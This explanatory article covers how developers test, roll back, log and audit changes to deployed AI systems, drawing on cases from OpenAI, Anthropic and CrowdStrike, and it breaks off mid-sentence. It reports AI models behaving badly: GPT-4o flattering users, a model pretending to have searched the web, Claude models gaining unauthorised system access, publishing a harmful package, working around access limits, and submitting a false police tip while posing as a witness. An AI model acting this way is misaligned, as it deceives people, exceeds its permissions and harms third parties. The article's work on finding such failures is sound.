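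*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) considers a harm that occurs once in a million queries. A service with a million queries a day would produce one case a day on average, but a test on 78,000 queries would have only a 7.5% chance of producing one.

Replaying old conversations can enlarge the sample without exposing anyone to the new model, but the sample size still limits how rare a failure testers can expect to detect. Williams and colleagues had about 700,000 answers from GPT-5.4 and aimed to rule out new kinds of misbehaviour above a rate of about 0.003%. This threshold is higher than 3/n because they assumed their auditors would need ten examples to notice a new pattern. They also warn that a catastrophic failure occurring once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of one million.

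Their forecasts for known problems were useful but sometimes far off. The simulation correctly predicted whether the rate of disallowed content would rise or fall in 12 of the 13 cases where it changed by at least half between models. Tests made of difficult prompts did so in 7. But the simulation underestimated "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator and behaves as if it had searched the web, by a factor of about 21. It forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, and the actual rate was 35.2. The researchers attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation and the live system.

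Angell and colleagues approach rare harms from the other side, by making them more frequent. They first asked five open models 313 harmful questions. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of them harmfully when it gave its single most likely response. After 10,000 attempts per question, at least one harmful answer had appeared for 74%. To avoid so many attempts, the researchers use a steering vector to create an unsafe version of the model, sample k answers from it and correct for the distortion:

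estimated rate = (1/k) Σᵢ h(xᵢ) p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

Here h is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise, p is the probability that the original model gives the answer, and q is the probability that the unsafe version does. If the unsafe version makes an answer a thousand times more likely, that answer is weighted by a thousandth. With this method, 500 samples can be enough to estimate a rate of about one in 10,000. The estimate applies only to the exact wording of the question, and a harmless rewording can shift the rate by several orders of magnitude. For severe harms, deliberate searches like this are still a better guide than a week of A/B testing that reveals no harm.

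### When the test counts the wrong errors

A larger sample does not help if the developer measures the wrong thing. The A/B test of OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update, for example, had looked favourable. Akhtyamov's simulation of a bank shows how serious this problem can become when software both proposes and accepts changes. The bank's program flags or clears alerts about customers. Analysts review every flagged case but only 5% of the cleared ones, so they see the false alarms but hardly any of the misses. After a change in the rules, the program raises too many false alarms, and the software that proposes changes tries out edits to correct this.

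Akhtyamov's admission gate tests each edit on past cases. It accepts an edit only if both conditions hold:

- the edit reduces the kind of error it is meant to fix, and the 95% confidence interval for the reduction lies above zero;
- the edit spoils no more than 0.5% of the cases that the current version gets right.

In one run, the software proposed that a formal designation should no longer count as a reason to flag someone. The edit removed 287 false alarms and added four, so it easily met the first condition. But it would also have reversed 864 of 6,696 correct decisions, mostly by clearing people the bank should have flagged, so the gate rejected it.

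Over 90 runs, the gate accepted 144 of 7,449 edits, and none of them increased errors on a held-out half of the case history. In a comparison without the gate, the software accepted any edit that reduced the errors visible to analysts. It accepted 550 edits, of which 309 were harmful, and in 49 of the 90 runs the program ended up missing more than 10% of the cases it should have flagged. In one group of runs it missed 79.7% of such cases on average while its false alarms fell to the ideal level, so a manager who watched only the false-alarm rate would not have seen the problem.

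When Akhtyamov left the old rule's labels on the past cases, the gate rejected all 8,490 edits, including 470 that made exactly the right correction. Someone therefore has to write down the new rule correctly before the gate can work. Even with the right labels, the gate rejected the correct edit 24 times in the hardest group of ten runs, because random noise pushed the share of spoiled cases above the 0.5% limit. Five of those runs never recovered. With a 1% limit, all ten recovered and the gate let no harmful edits through.

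Zero harmful edits out of 144 is also weaker evidence than it looks. The held-out cases came from the same stream as the gate's own cases and followed the same labelling rule, so an edit that passed on one half would almost always pass on the other, as Akhtyamov acknowledges. The contrast with the ungated runs is more informative. Neither set-up used a language model. A fixed rule with 2% random errors stood in for the agent, and a random search through a short list proposed the edits. A model that rewrites instructions in free text could introduce faults that no such list contains.

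### Three changes to Claude Code

The changes that Anthropic made to Claude Code in March and April 2026 are a real case of tests that missed what users noticed.

| Change | Live | Evidence before release | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort cut from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Slightly worse results, much shorter waits | Users' feedback |
| Deletion of old reasoning in idle sessions | 26 March to 10 April | Passed code reviews and several kinds of test | An investigation of over a week |
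| Length limit in the system prompt | 16 to 20 April | No drop in several weeks of tests | A 3% drop on one broader evaluation |

Anthropic misjudged what users wanted when it lowered the default reasoning effort. Its tests had correctly shown a small loss of quality, and it thought the shorter waits were worth it. It explained the new default in a message inside the program. Users said they would rather have the better answers and choose less effort for simple tasks themselves, and Anthropic later called its decision "the wrong tradeoff". A randomised comparison of the two defaults could have revealed this preference while most users still had the old default.

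The repeated deletion of old reasoning was a bug. If a user in an affected session sent a message while Claude was in the middle of a task, the bug deleted even the reasoning behind that task. Two unrelated experiments hid the bug from Anthropic's staff. One was an internal test of how the server queues messages. The other changed how the program displays reasoning. It suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, even when staff tried the builds meant for customers, so they were in effect testing a different configuration from the one that was failing.

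Anthropic described idle sessions as a corner case, but Willison had 11 of them open when the post-mortem appeared and estimated spending more time in such sessions than in fresh ones. If a fault affects only a share s of sessions, its average effect over all sessions shrinks in proportion to s, and the sample needed to detect it grows by roughly 1/s². Detecting a fault that affects 5% of sessions therefore takes roughly 400 times as many sessions as detecting one with the same effect on every session. The developer can avoid this increase by comparing only idle sessions in both groups, but must first think of idle sessions as a category to test.

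The length limit went live on the same day as a new model, Opus 4.7, so a comparison of the weeks before and after could not have separated their effects. Anthropic found the damage by removing lines from the system prompt and running a wider set of evaluations. If a 3% drop means a fall from 60% to 57% of tasks solved, detecting it takes about 4,200 independent tasks per version, by the formula above. Running both versions on the same tasks reduces that number, but a few hundred may still be too few.

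Anthropic had begun investigating complaints in early March, but they at first looked like normal variation in feedback because each change affected different users at different times. InfoQ describes an audit by one user, Stella Laurenzo, of 6,852 session files and 234,760 tool calls, which found that Claude had shifted from researching a problem first to editing straight away.

Anthropic has since promised to run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and it continues to test the effect of individual lines. More of its staff will use the exact public build. Any change that might make the model less capable will go through a soak period (limited use before wider release), more evaluations and a gradual rollout. Anthropic also reran its automated code review on the faulty deletion routine. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it had all the relevant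 code, and Opus 4.6 did not.

The wider evaluations directly address the length limit, since one of them found the drop it caused. A gradual rollout would have reduced the number of people affected by each of the three changes. It would have revealed the faults sooner only if Anthropic had measured the quality of live coding sessions and compared users with and without each change.

### Users as test subjects

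An A/B test detects a harmful change by exposing some users to it. In the example with 78,000 conversations per group, the new version produces about 39 more harmful answers than the old one would. Releasing it to everyone on a service with a million conversations a day would produce 500 more every day, so the test does much less harm. But the users it harms usually do not know they are in an experiment.

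Some users consider any such test unethical unless the company tells participants and lets them opt out. But people who know about a test may behave differently, and those who opt out may differ from those who stay. The Copilot team surveyed about 200 heavy users who knew they were in an internal experiment. Of the 25 who replied, 22 had noticed no change in quality and three had noticed an improvement. The team gives the users' awareness of the experiment as one reason to treat these answers with caution.

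A test can also affect people outside it. On 22 April 2026, Anthropic's pricing page showed Claude Code only on plans costing at least $100 a month, although it had been part of the $20 plan. Amol Avasare, the company's head of growth, said on Twitter that this was a test on about 2% of new sign-ups and that existing subscribers kept their access. Willison (2026), in *Is Claude Code going to cost $100/month?*, objected that everyone could see the new page, that it had alarmed people who relied on the product, and that an employee's tweet was the wrong way to announce the test. Willison, who teaches people to use Claude Code, also saw little point in teaching a tool that most of his students could not afford.

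Anthropic restored the page within hours. Avasare called changing it a mistake, but the test on new sign-ups apparently continued. Thibault Sottiaux, who leads engineering on OpenAI's Codex, promised that OpenAI would consult users well before important changes. A count of sign-ups in the 2% would not have measured the distrust among the other 98%. Anthropic was testing price and access, not model behaviour, but the same lesson applies to tests of model behaviour.

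Unannounced prompt changes drew similar complaints. InfoQ quotes a commenter who found it deceptive to publish benchmark results and then change the system prompt used to obtain them, and who asked Anthropic to at least tell users. Some users said they felt "gaslit" when the company's first response implied that nothing was wrong. In the post-mortem, Anthropic replied that it never intentionally degrades its models. It reset all subscribers' usage limits and opened an account on X to explain its product decisions.

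Anthropic handled a later change more openly. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* stated that new sessions on several plans would start in auto mode, where a classifier checks the assistant's actions, from 14 August. Users who had pinned another default kept it. Enterprise customers had to opt in for the time being, so that their administrators could review the change first. These measures are compatible with a staged release and give organisations with their own approval procedures time to use them.

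For riskier questions, a developer can pay people to take part. Willison describes a test related to auto mode with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, the testers were asked for permission to run a clearly dangerous command, and the organisers recorded whether they approved it. The request was a trick, but the testers had agreed to paid test work, whereas customers would have been working on their own projects. OpenAI's replay method doesn't expose any users to the new model. It uses conversations from people who let the company use their data to improve models.

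Replacing the users with language models would avoid the problem of consent. In *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (2026), Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren of Spotify examined when this gives the right answer. A developer can correct the models' responses using data from real people, but has to assume that the correction also holds for the new change and the new group of users. The researchers conclude that these assumptions, which a randomised test on real users does not need, are hardest to justify where replacing users would bring the greatest benefit.

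## Rollback: how fast a change can be undone, and what stays damaged

Tests on a small share of users miss some faults, so a developer also needs a way to undo a change that has already reached everyone. A rollback restores an earlier version of a configuration or model. Rolling back a prompt can take minutes, because the operator points the software at the old file and the next request uses it. But users are exposed to a fault from the moment of release until the rollback is complete, and restoring the old version usually takes only a small part of that time.

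### From release to recovery

The life of a bad change has four stages:

- detection, until someone recognises the fault;
- decision, until someone with the authority to act chooses a remedy;
- propagation, until the remedy reaches every server or device;
- verification, until the developer has confirmed that the fault is gone everywhere.

If N is the number of conversations per day and δ is the added rate of harm, the expected number of extra harms is

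H = N × δ × (t_detection + t_decision + t_propagation + t_verification)

A service with 10 million conversations a day and one added harm per 10,000 conversations produces 1,000 extra harms a day.

| Total time | Extra harms, all users | Extra harms, 1% of users |
|---|---|---|
| Four hours | about 170 | about 2 |
| Three days | 3,000 | 30 |
| Six weeks | 42,000 | 420 |

The formula slightly overstates the total because the fault affects fewer requests as the remedy propagates, and harm continues during verification only if the remedy has failed somewhere.

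Suppose the three days consist of 60 hours to detect the fault, six to decide what to do, four to propagate the rollback and two to verify it. Propagating the rollback instantly would prevent about 170 of the 3,000 harms, while detecting the fault in half the time would prevent 1,250.

A staged release reduces the daily harm but can also delay detection. If one in 50 harmed users complains and the developer acts after ten complaints, the fault will harm about 500 people before the developer acts. That takes half a day at full release and 50 days at 1% of traffic. After a week at 1%, the developer will have received only one or two complaints and will probably widen the release, unless a comparison of users with and without the change has already revealed the fault.

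In practice too, detecting a fault takes longer than undoing it. Anthropic's three changes to Claude Code stayed live for 34, 15 and four days, although ending the four-day one only required deleting an instruction. Faults that nobody complains about can last much longer. In January 2026 an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems during a cybersecurity test that should have had no internet connection. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company had the evidence in storage but identified the incident only in August, about seven months later, because its first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, had missed a set of relevant test runs. It then searched roughly 481 million transcripts, using an automatic first pass to select 9.2 million for Claude to review, and found no further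 cases as serious.

### Two remedies for one fault: GPT-4o in April 2025

OpenAI used both a prompt change and a return to old weights to address the flattery in its GPT-4o update, so the case is a useful test of the claim that interventions are quicker to undo.

Before release, the update did well on OpenAI's offline evaluations, including those of behaviour, and in an A/B test of ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use among a small number of users. Some of the expert testers who try out each new model reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but the testers did not explicitly flag it and none of the pre-release evaluations tracked it. OpenAI chose the measurements over the testers' impressions and released the update, a decision it later called "the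 wrong call".

The A/B test was badly suited to finding this fault because its measurements included the same user ratings that had served as a new training signal. A model that had learned to please raters would tend both to flatter people and to score well. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. Willison, commenting on OpenAI's fuller account, thought the biggest mistake was letting automated evaluations and A/B tests overrule the testers.

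The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone on Friday. OpenAI monitored usage and feedback for the next two days, and by Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night the company changed the system prompt, which it says quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous weights. This took around 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new problems.

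The prompt change was faster than the rollback, but detection took longer than either. The faulty model was fully live for about four days, from Friday to Tuesday, and the new prompt covered roughly the last day and a half. Even a perfect patch would have prevented only a little over a third of the exposure. Without a system prompt to edit, OpenAI could have started the rollback on Sunday night, and compared with that, the patch prevented at most about a day of exposure. These estimates are rough because OpenAI gives days instead of exact times and does not say how much harm remained after the patch.

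Restoring the old weights also had an advantage over changing the prompt, because OpenAI needed to know only that the previous model had behaved better. To write a corrective instruction, it had to know what was wrong with the answers and trust a new combination of prompt and model that it had put together in a hurry. OpenAI was still investigating the cause on 2 May, several days after the rollback.

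A developer can undo retraining quickly by restoring the old weights, but correcting the retrained model is slow. OpenAI took a day to restore its old weights. It could not have produced new weights in that time that kept the update's improvements without the flattery, and it was still testing fixes when it published its first account. Changing a prompt therefore has a larger advantage over retraining when the developer needs a new behaviour than when an acceptable earlier version already exists.

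Most of the changes OpenAI promised apply before a rollback. It is adding tests for sycophancy and will let concerns about behaviour block a release even when the A/B results look good. For some updates, it plans an opt-in trial with users who want to give direct feedback. It also promised to announce even subtle updates. It had not announced this one because it expected the effect to be small, so users who noticed a difference had no announcement to explain it.

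### A revert that did not repair the damage

Detecting a fault quickly does not guarantee recovery, as a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike showed in July 2024. Its Falcon product detects attacks using a program, called a sensor, that runs on customers' computers. CrowdStrike regularly updates the sensor with configuration files that describe suspicious behaviour. These files contain data, not program code, and are separate from the sensor's AI models. They still resemble an AI system's deployment configuration because they let the company change what Falcon does without releasing a new version of the main software.

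CrowdStrike released a faulty file at 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024 and reverted it 78 minutes later, at 05:27, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). Microsoft estimated in *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) that the update affected 8.5 million Windows devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) explains that the sensor expected 20 input fields but received 21. The mismatch made the sensor read memory outside the permitted range, which crashed Windows.

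Computers that came online after the revert never received the faulty file, but the correction did not help many of those that had already crashed. CrowdStrike acknowledged in *Tech Alert Windows crashes related to Falcon Sensor* (2024) that some could not stay online long enough to download it. The workaround was to start each machine in safe mode and delete the file, according to GeekWire's *CrowdStrike outage hits 8.5M Windows devices*. If that took 15 minutes per machine, repairing all 8.5 million by hand would have taken about 2.1 million hours of work.

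CrowdStrike introduced automated repair methods on 22 July. By 24 July the number of Windows sensors online was more than 97% of its level the week before the update, and by 29 July it was about 99%, which is within the normal weekly variation. These percentages include sensors on machines that never crashed, so the share of crashed machines still waiting for repair on 24 July must have been larger than the share of all sensors still offline.

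A bad update to an assistant installed on customers' own machines can disable the program that would download the correction. A hosted chatbot is less exposed to this problem because the developer controls the servers and can restart them.

### What a safe rollback requires

To undo a change, the developer needs a copy of an earlier version that still works with the rest of the system. CrowdStrike let customers stay one or two versions behind on its sensor software, and it released each new version first to its own staff, then to early adopters and then to all customers. The faulty configuration file bypassed this process and was released with less testing because CrowdStrike used such files to respond quickly to new threats. The company relied instead on an automatic validator, which had a bug that let the file through, and on the fact that four earlier files of the same type had worked.

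The mismatch between 20 and 21 fields also shows why versions have to match. In an AI system, a mismatch often causes worse answers instead of a crash, so it is harder to notice. For example, many retrieval indexes store each document as a list of numbers computed by a separate model. To find relevant passages, the software uses the same model to turn the user's question into numbers and compares the two lists. If the developer restores the old version of that model but keeps the new index, the search can return irrelevant passages without an error message. Restoring a whole manifest that the developer has already tested avoids this, and also keeps steering vectors and classifier cutoffs matched to their model.

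Some data, such as users' saved preferences and conversations, does not belong in the manifest. After a rollback, the older software has to be able to read whatever the newer version wrote. Developers can test this by installing the new version in a test environment, using it for a while, then returning to the old one and checking that everything still works. After the outage, CrowdStrike added tests of updates and rollbacks to its list of planned improvements.

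An automatic trigger shortens detection and decision by restoring the old version whenever a measurement crosses a limit. Suppose the service with 10 million conversations a day normally gives a harmful answer in 0.1% of them, or about 1,667 every four hours. This count varies by chance, with a standard deviation of √1,667, or about 41. The bad change adds 167 harmful answers, about four standard deviations. A rule that triggers a rollback when a four-hour count is three standard deviations above normal would have about an 85% chance of catching the change at the first check. It would also cause about three needless rollbacks a year.

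Easy reversal can help developers detect faults sooner because it makes a sensitive alarm practical. A needless rollback wastes little time if it only restores a prompt. If each rollback takes a day of replacing weights, the developer will want a higher alarm threshold, which delays detection.

The calculation assumes an accurate count of harmful answers and a stable normal rate. Since the rate drifts, the rollback trigger should compare the new version with a group still on the old one. A trigger based on the ratings in OpenAI's A/B test would probably have left the flattering version of GPT-4o in place.

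After a rollback, developers have to check every place where the model runs, including internal ones. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how filters were missing on the platforms where contractors give feedback on Anthropic's models. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report had not considered these platforms. The company thinks it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short, but it now rates the risk its models posed in February as low instead of very low. It also now thinks it more likely that there are similar problems it does not know about. A developer who checks only the main product after a rollback could miss a faulty version elsewhere in the same way, although this gap was not caused by a failed rollback.

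If the software stores the live manifest's hash with each answer, the developer can search for the faulty version's hash to find where it is still in use. The developer should also rerun the test that revealed the fault, because the behaviour may persist even when the hash is right. A long conversation may still contain answers from the faulty version, and the restored model will process them as part of its input. OpenAI found that users' stored memory sometimes made sycophancy worse, but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

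### When the earlier version is more dangerous

A rollback also removes the improvements made since the earlier version. In the imaginary helpdesk assistant, the developer can return from version 43 to version 42 and lose only the shorter answers. Returning to version 41 would also bring back the old opening hours. Outdated hours are an inconvenience, but in a system that handles dangerous requests, a rollback may remove a safeguard.

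A report quoted by WDBO, a Florida radio station, describes how Anthropic's biology safeguards differ between older and newer models. The safeguards on older models were less strict and mainly kept novices from information that would help them recreate known bioweapons. Newer models can assist with complex research, and Anthropic can no longer give the same assurance about them, so it has put stronger restrictions on models such as Fable 5. If an operator kept Fable 5 live but restored an older model's filters, perhaps because users complained about too many blocked requests, a more capable model would run with safeguards meant for a weaker one. Restoring the older model together with its own filters would avoid that mismatch.

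Rolling back can also undo a security fix. If version 43 closes a loophole that attackers already know about, returning to version 42 reopens it. The developer then has to judge which version's fault is worse, possibly within minutes. It helps to decide in advance which versions should not be restored. The manifest can mark those versions, and the software can block them from loading.

When no earlier version is acceptable, the developer can switch off the affected feature, send requests to another model or release a corrected version. The EU AI Act can require providers to withdraw or disable high-risk systems that break its rules. Switching off a feature is often safer than a hurried repair, but it deprives users of a service they may rely on. The plan for switching off a hospital's report-drafting system, for instance, has to include enough staff to write the reports by hand.

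### What a rollback cannot restore

Rollback changes only future answers, so it can't undo what people and other systems have already done with past ones. OpenAI said the flattering version of GPT-4o could encourage impulsive actions. If someone had resigned from a job or ended a relationship on its encouragement, restoring the old weights would not have reversed that decision. OpenAI had about 500 million weekly users at the time and has not estimated how many acted on such answers.

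Copies cause a similar problem. During one of Anthropic's cybersecurity tests in 2026, a Claude model published a harmful software package that was online for only about an hour. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported that the package ran on 15 real systems in that time.

AI agents increase the number of irreversible effects because they can send messages, submit forms and delete files without a person approving each step. On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. Anthropic had asked the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) quotes the tip, in which the model posed as a witness and claimed to have seen someone who matched the description near the street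 named on the page. The model's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but did not prohibit submitting forms.

Anthropic told the police that it discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days later. CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026) confirms that Anthropic notified them on 7 October, nine days after that. The police then found the message in the website's records. It had gone to spam and never reached homicide investigators, though officials did not explain why. They called the delay "unacceptable". Landymore's *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* (2026) quotes a statement in which the department credited its own safeguards with limiting the impact.

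Restoring an earlier version of the model or the instructions could not have withdrawn the tip. An extra sentence in the instructions might have prevented it, but adding that sentence later would have protected only other websites. If the tip had reached detectives in July, they could have spent weeks on a false lead before Anthropic knew there was anything to correct.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups the tip with other cases in which Claude submitted sensitive forms, ran commands on a server through a software flaw or worked around access restrictions. It describes their real-world impact as minimal. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*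 (2026) reports that Anthropic is also modifying its training to make such behaviour less likely. As with GPT-4o, the quick measure was a configuration change, and the company looked to training for a lasting correction.

A developer can make some actions reversible by delaying them. An agent's emails can wait in a queue for ten minutes, and deleted files can stay in a recovery folder for a month. The delay has to be longer than it usually takes to detect a fault, so the recovery folder would help with most of the faults described here and the email queue with very few. A delay of weeks would make a message to the police, a hospital or a bank useless, so the developer can instead require a person to approve each one before the agent sends it.

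## Logs: tracing an output to its causes and reproducing it

When a harmful output has already had its effect, as with the false tip in Philadelphia, the developer still has to find out what caused it. A manifest identifies the live configuration, but it doesn't show what the user wrote, which documents the search returned, or whether a classifier sent the request to another model. The software has to log those details for every answer.

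### What a log entry has to contain

Here is a log entry for the imaginary helpdesk assistant during the trial of version 43. The customer was in the comparison group, which still had version 42.

```
time          2026-11-03 14:07:22 UTC
manifest      helpdesk-42            d58b...
test group    comparison, trial of helpdesk-43
prompt slots  date = 3 November 2026
input         full conversation      9a40...
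retrieved     passages 18 and 203    full text
tool calls    order lookup -> "shipped 1 November"
sampling      temperature 0.2, seed 77120
classifier    filter-7 score 0.31, cutoff 0.80
answered by   open-model-8b, no fallback
answer        full text              c2e8...
```

The manifest's hash covers the configuration, so the rest of the entry only has to record what varies between requests. The software should store each tool response word for word, because repeating an order lookup after the parcel has arrived will return a different result. The seed is the starting value for the random choices the software makes when it picks each token.

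Logging a classifier's score is more useful than logging only that the request passed. If the developer considers lowering the cutoff from 0.80 to 0.70, the stored scores show which past answers the stricter filter would have blocked. Logging the test group lets the developer explain why two customers got different answers to the same question on the same day. Logs of staff sessions should include the test group too, because two internal experiments hid the Claude Code deletion bug from Anthropic's employees. For an agent, the log needs an entry for each step, because a misleading tool response at step 3 can cause a mistake at step 30.

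### Showing a change, explaining an answer, repeating an answer

A developer may want to use these records for three purposes, and each needs more information than the one above it in this table.

| Goal | What the developer needs | What can prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Show what changed | The series of manifests in a hash-chained log | A change that bypasses the log |
| Explain one answer | The log entry and a way to rerun that configuration | Several causes acting together |
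| Produce the same answer again | All of the above, plus the same hardware, software and order of arithmetic | Provider updates, changed tools, other users' requests |

A log can make configuration changes auditable without making a hosted model's behaviour reproducible, but the two are easy to confuse. Akhtyamov confused them in an earlier presentation of the bank simulation, until a referee objected. The revised paper states that its log provides only auditability.

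Explaining an answer means finding which part of the input or configuration caused it. Suppose the helpdesk assistant told a customer that refunds take 30 days instead of 14. The investigator reruns the logged request 100 times, then another 100 times without passage 203. If the wrong figure appears in 90 answers with the passage and in two without it, the passage is very probably the cause. This method fails if the system prompt contains the same wrong figure, because removing either source leaves the other in place, so the investigator then has to remove both. An operator who has the model's weights can also calculate how probable the logged answer was with and without the passage, which avoids regenerating it.

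None of this requires the model to repeat its original answer exactly. Exact repetition is useful mainly for checking the log. If the logged inputs produce the same 300-word answer again, that is strong evidence that the log entry is accurate and omits nothing important.

### Why the same request can produce a different answer

Attempts to reproduce an output from a hosted model can fail because the provider has changed something since the original run. Akhtyamov lists four precautions: a pinned model version, fixed sampling settings, stored tool responses and canary probes, which are fixed questions that the customer sends regularly to see whether the answers change. Stored tool responses help only while the model makes the same calls as in the original run. If it looks up a different order, for example, the log won't contain the response.

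An unchanged model can give different answers to identical inputs, even at a temperature of zero, when the software always picks the most probable token. In September 2025, the AI company Thinking Machines Lab published *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which explains why.

Computers store most of the numbers in a neural network with limited precision and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and adds 1230, 1, 4 and 4. If it adds from left to right, each small number is rounded away and the result is 1230. If it adds the numbers in pairs, it gets 1230 and 8, and their sum rounds to 1240.

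The order in which the numbers are added depends on how busy the server is. To save time, a server processes many users' requests together in a batch on a graphics processor (GPU). *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) explains that with a single request, the GPU splits each sum between several processing units, so the numbers are added in pairs. With many requests, every unit is already busy, so each one adds up a whole row from left to right. A user's answer can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service, even though the model never mixes their text with the user's.

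Thinking Machines Lab got different results when it multiplied the same row once alone and once in a batch of 2,048. When it ran the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on one GPU, the results were identical every time. This ruled out a popular explanation, that the units finish in an unpredictable order, as the main cause of the differences.

These differences are usually tiny and change the text only when two tokens are almost equally probable. In the main experiment, the researchers asked Qwen3-235B, a large open model, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at a temperature of zero. They got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were the same for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 continued with Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City".

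Once two runs of the same request differ by one token, their texts soon diverge, because the model processes its own earlier words as input. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 requests one at a time and then again in changing batches. Typically hundreds of tokens matched before the first difference, and almost none did afterwards. According to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, changing the number or type of GPUs also alters the answers. The effect is especially large in reasoning models, where an early rounding difference can change the chain of thought and affect accuracy.

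This also makes canary probes harder to interpret. A customer who asks about Feynman once a day and one day gets "New York City" can't conclude that the model was updated, because the unchanged model gives that answer in eight of 1,000 cases. The customer has to compare many answers from each period, and even a clear shift may only mean the server was busier.

### What exact repetition costs

Thinking Machines Lab solved the problem with batch-invariant routines, which add numbers in the same order however many requests are in the batch. With these routines, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical, but the software ran more slowly. In a separate test of a smaller model on one GPU, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version and 42 seconds with an improved attention routine. The researchers had done little to optimise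 the code. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how SGLang, a program for running language models on servers, adopted the approach the same month.

Later measurements showed a larger slowdown on busy servers. Gond and colleagues had SGLang process ten ordinary requests at once, at 845 tokens per second in total. Adding an eleventh ordinary request raised the total to 931. When the eleventh request instead needed an exactly repeatable answer, the whole batch had to use the slower routines and ran less than half as fast, at 415 tokens per second.

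In their alternative, the server generates tokens in the usual fast way but holds them back briefly. It then recomputes them in groups of a fixed size, which keeps the order of additions the same, and releases those that match. If a token differs, the server discards everything from that point and continues from the last match. More than half of the requests needed no correction. Only requests for repeatable answers need this extra work, so a bank could ask for them for credit decisions but not for general enquiries.

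Most standard routines give a request the same result anywhere in a batch, provided the batch size stays the same. Zhao and colleagues' system therefore processes each user's prompt alone and then pads every batch to a constant size with dummy entries. For one step with 32 requests, the standard software took 19.4 milliseconds, the batch-invariant routines 88.4 and Zhao and colleagues' system 32.6. Across several models and workloads, their system produced 15% to 324% more tokens per second than the batch-invariant routines.

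Their guarantee holds only for the same weights, sampling settings, hardware, software and division of the model among GPUs, so a log entry meant for exact repetition must also record these. The repeatable mode must also have been on when the model generated the original answer, because otherwise that answer depended on a batch that nobody recorded. Gond and colleagues suggest that the overhead may explain why operators mostly confine such modes to debugging and verification. Most answers therefore can't be reliably regenerated, and the stored text is the only exact record of them.

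### Why outputs alone cannot identify the cause

Someone outside the company usually sees only the system's answers, not its logs. *The Invisible Editorial Layer* (Camargo, 2026) proves that no one can tell from answers alone whether a behaviour comes from the weights or from an intervention.

The proof uses logits, the scores a model assigns to each possible next token. The software converts each logit z into a probability proportional to eᶻ. Adding log m to a token's logit therefore multiplies that token's eᶻ by m, before the software rescales the values to sum to one.

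Suppose an assistant recommends brand A with probability 0.6 and brand B with probability 0.4. The operator adds log 0.5 to the score for A and log 1.75 to the score for B.

| | Brand A | Brand B |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Multiplied by | 0.5 | 1.75 |
| What users receive | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| A retrained model with no intervention | 0.3 | 0.7 |

The new shares already sum to one. Another company could train a model to recommend A with probability 0.3 and B with probability 0.7, and add nothing to its scores. If an auditor asks each system 10,000 times, each will recommend A about 3,000 times. Asking a million times would estimate the probability more precisely, but wouldn't show how the system produces it.

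The general proof is just as short. Let P(w) be the model's probability for option w, and Q(w) any probability the operator would prefer. Adding log[Q(w)/P(w)] to each score gives

P(w) × Q(w)/P(w) = Q(w)

The only condition is that Q gives no weight to any option that has no weight under the original model. Any such Q could therefore come from the original model with an intervention or from a different model without one. Camargo argues that hidden prompts, retrieved documents and steering vectors create the same ambiguity.

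An auditor can still detect a preference. Camargo suggests asking the assistant to compare brand A with brand B, then B with A, and checking whether it favours the same brand both times. If the auditor has a trusted copy of the model, a difference between its answers and the live system's shows that something has changed, but the cause could be newer weights, a prompt or a filter. Camargo calls such hidden commercial influence "Probability Placement". The paper's analysis is theoretical and does not establish that any major provider does this.

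An operator may find it hard to imitate a retrained model on every question, and a clumsy intervention may slow the responses or produce odd wording. An auditor who notices these signs has reason to suspect an intervention but can't be certain, because training can also produce odd wording.

### Access and attestation

An auditor could find the cause of the preference in the brand case by running the stored weights with every intervention switched off. If brand A then gets 0.6, the intervention caused the preference. If it gets 0.3, the preference was in the weights. The token probabilities that some services report help only if the service calculates them before it adjusts the scores, since both systems give 0.3 afterwards. With either method, the auditor needs to know that the weights and settings being examined are the ones that real users get.

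Remote attestation is meant to provide that assurance. The operator runs the model's software inside a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer whose hardware can measure what has been loaded and sign the result. Camargo proposes a signed statement of the form

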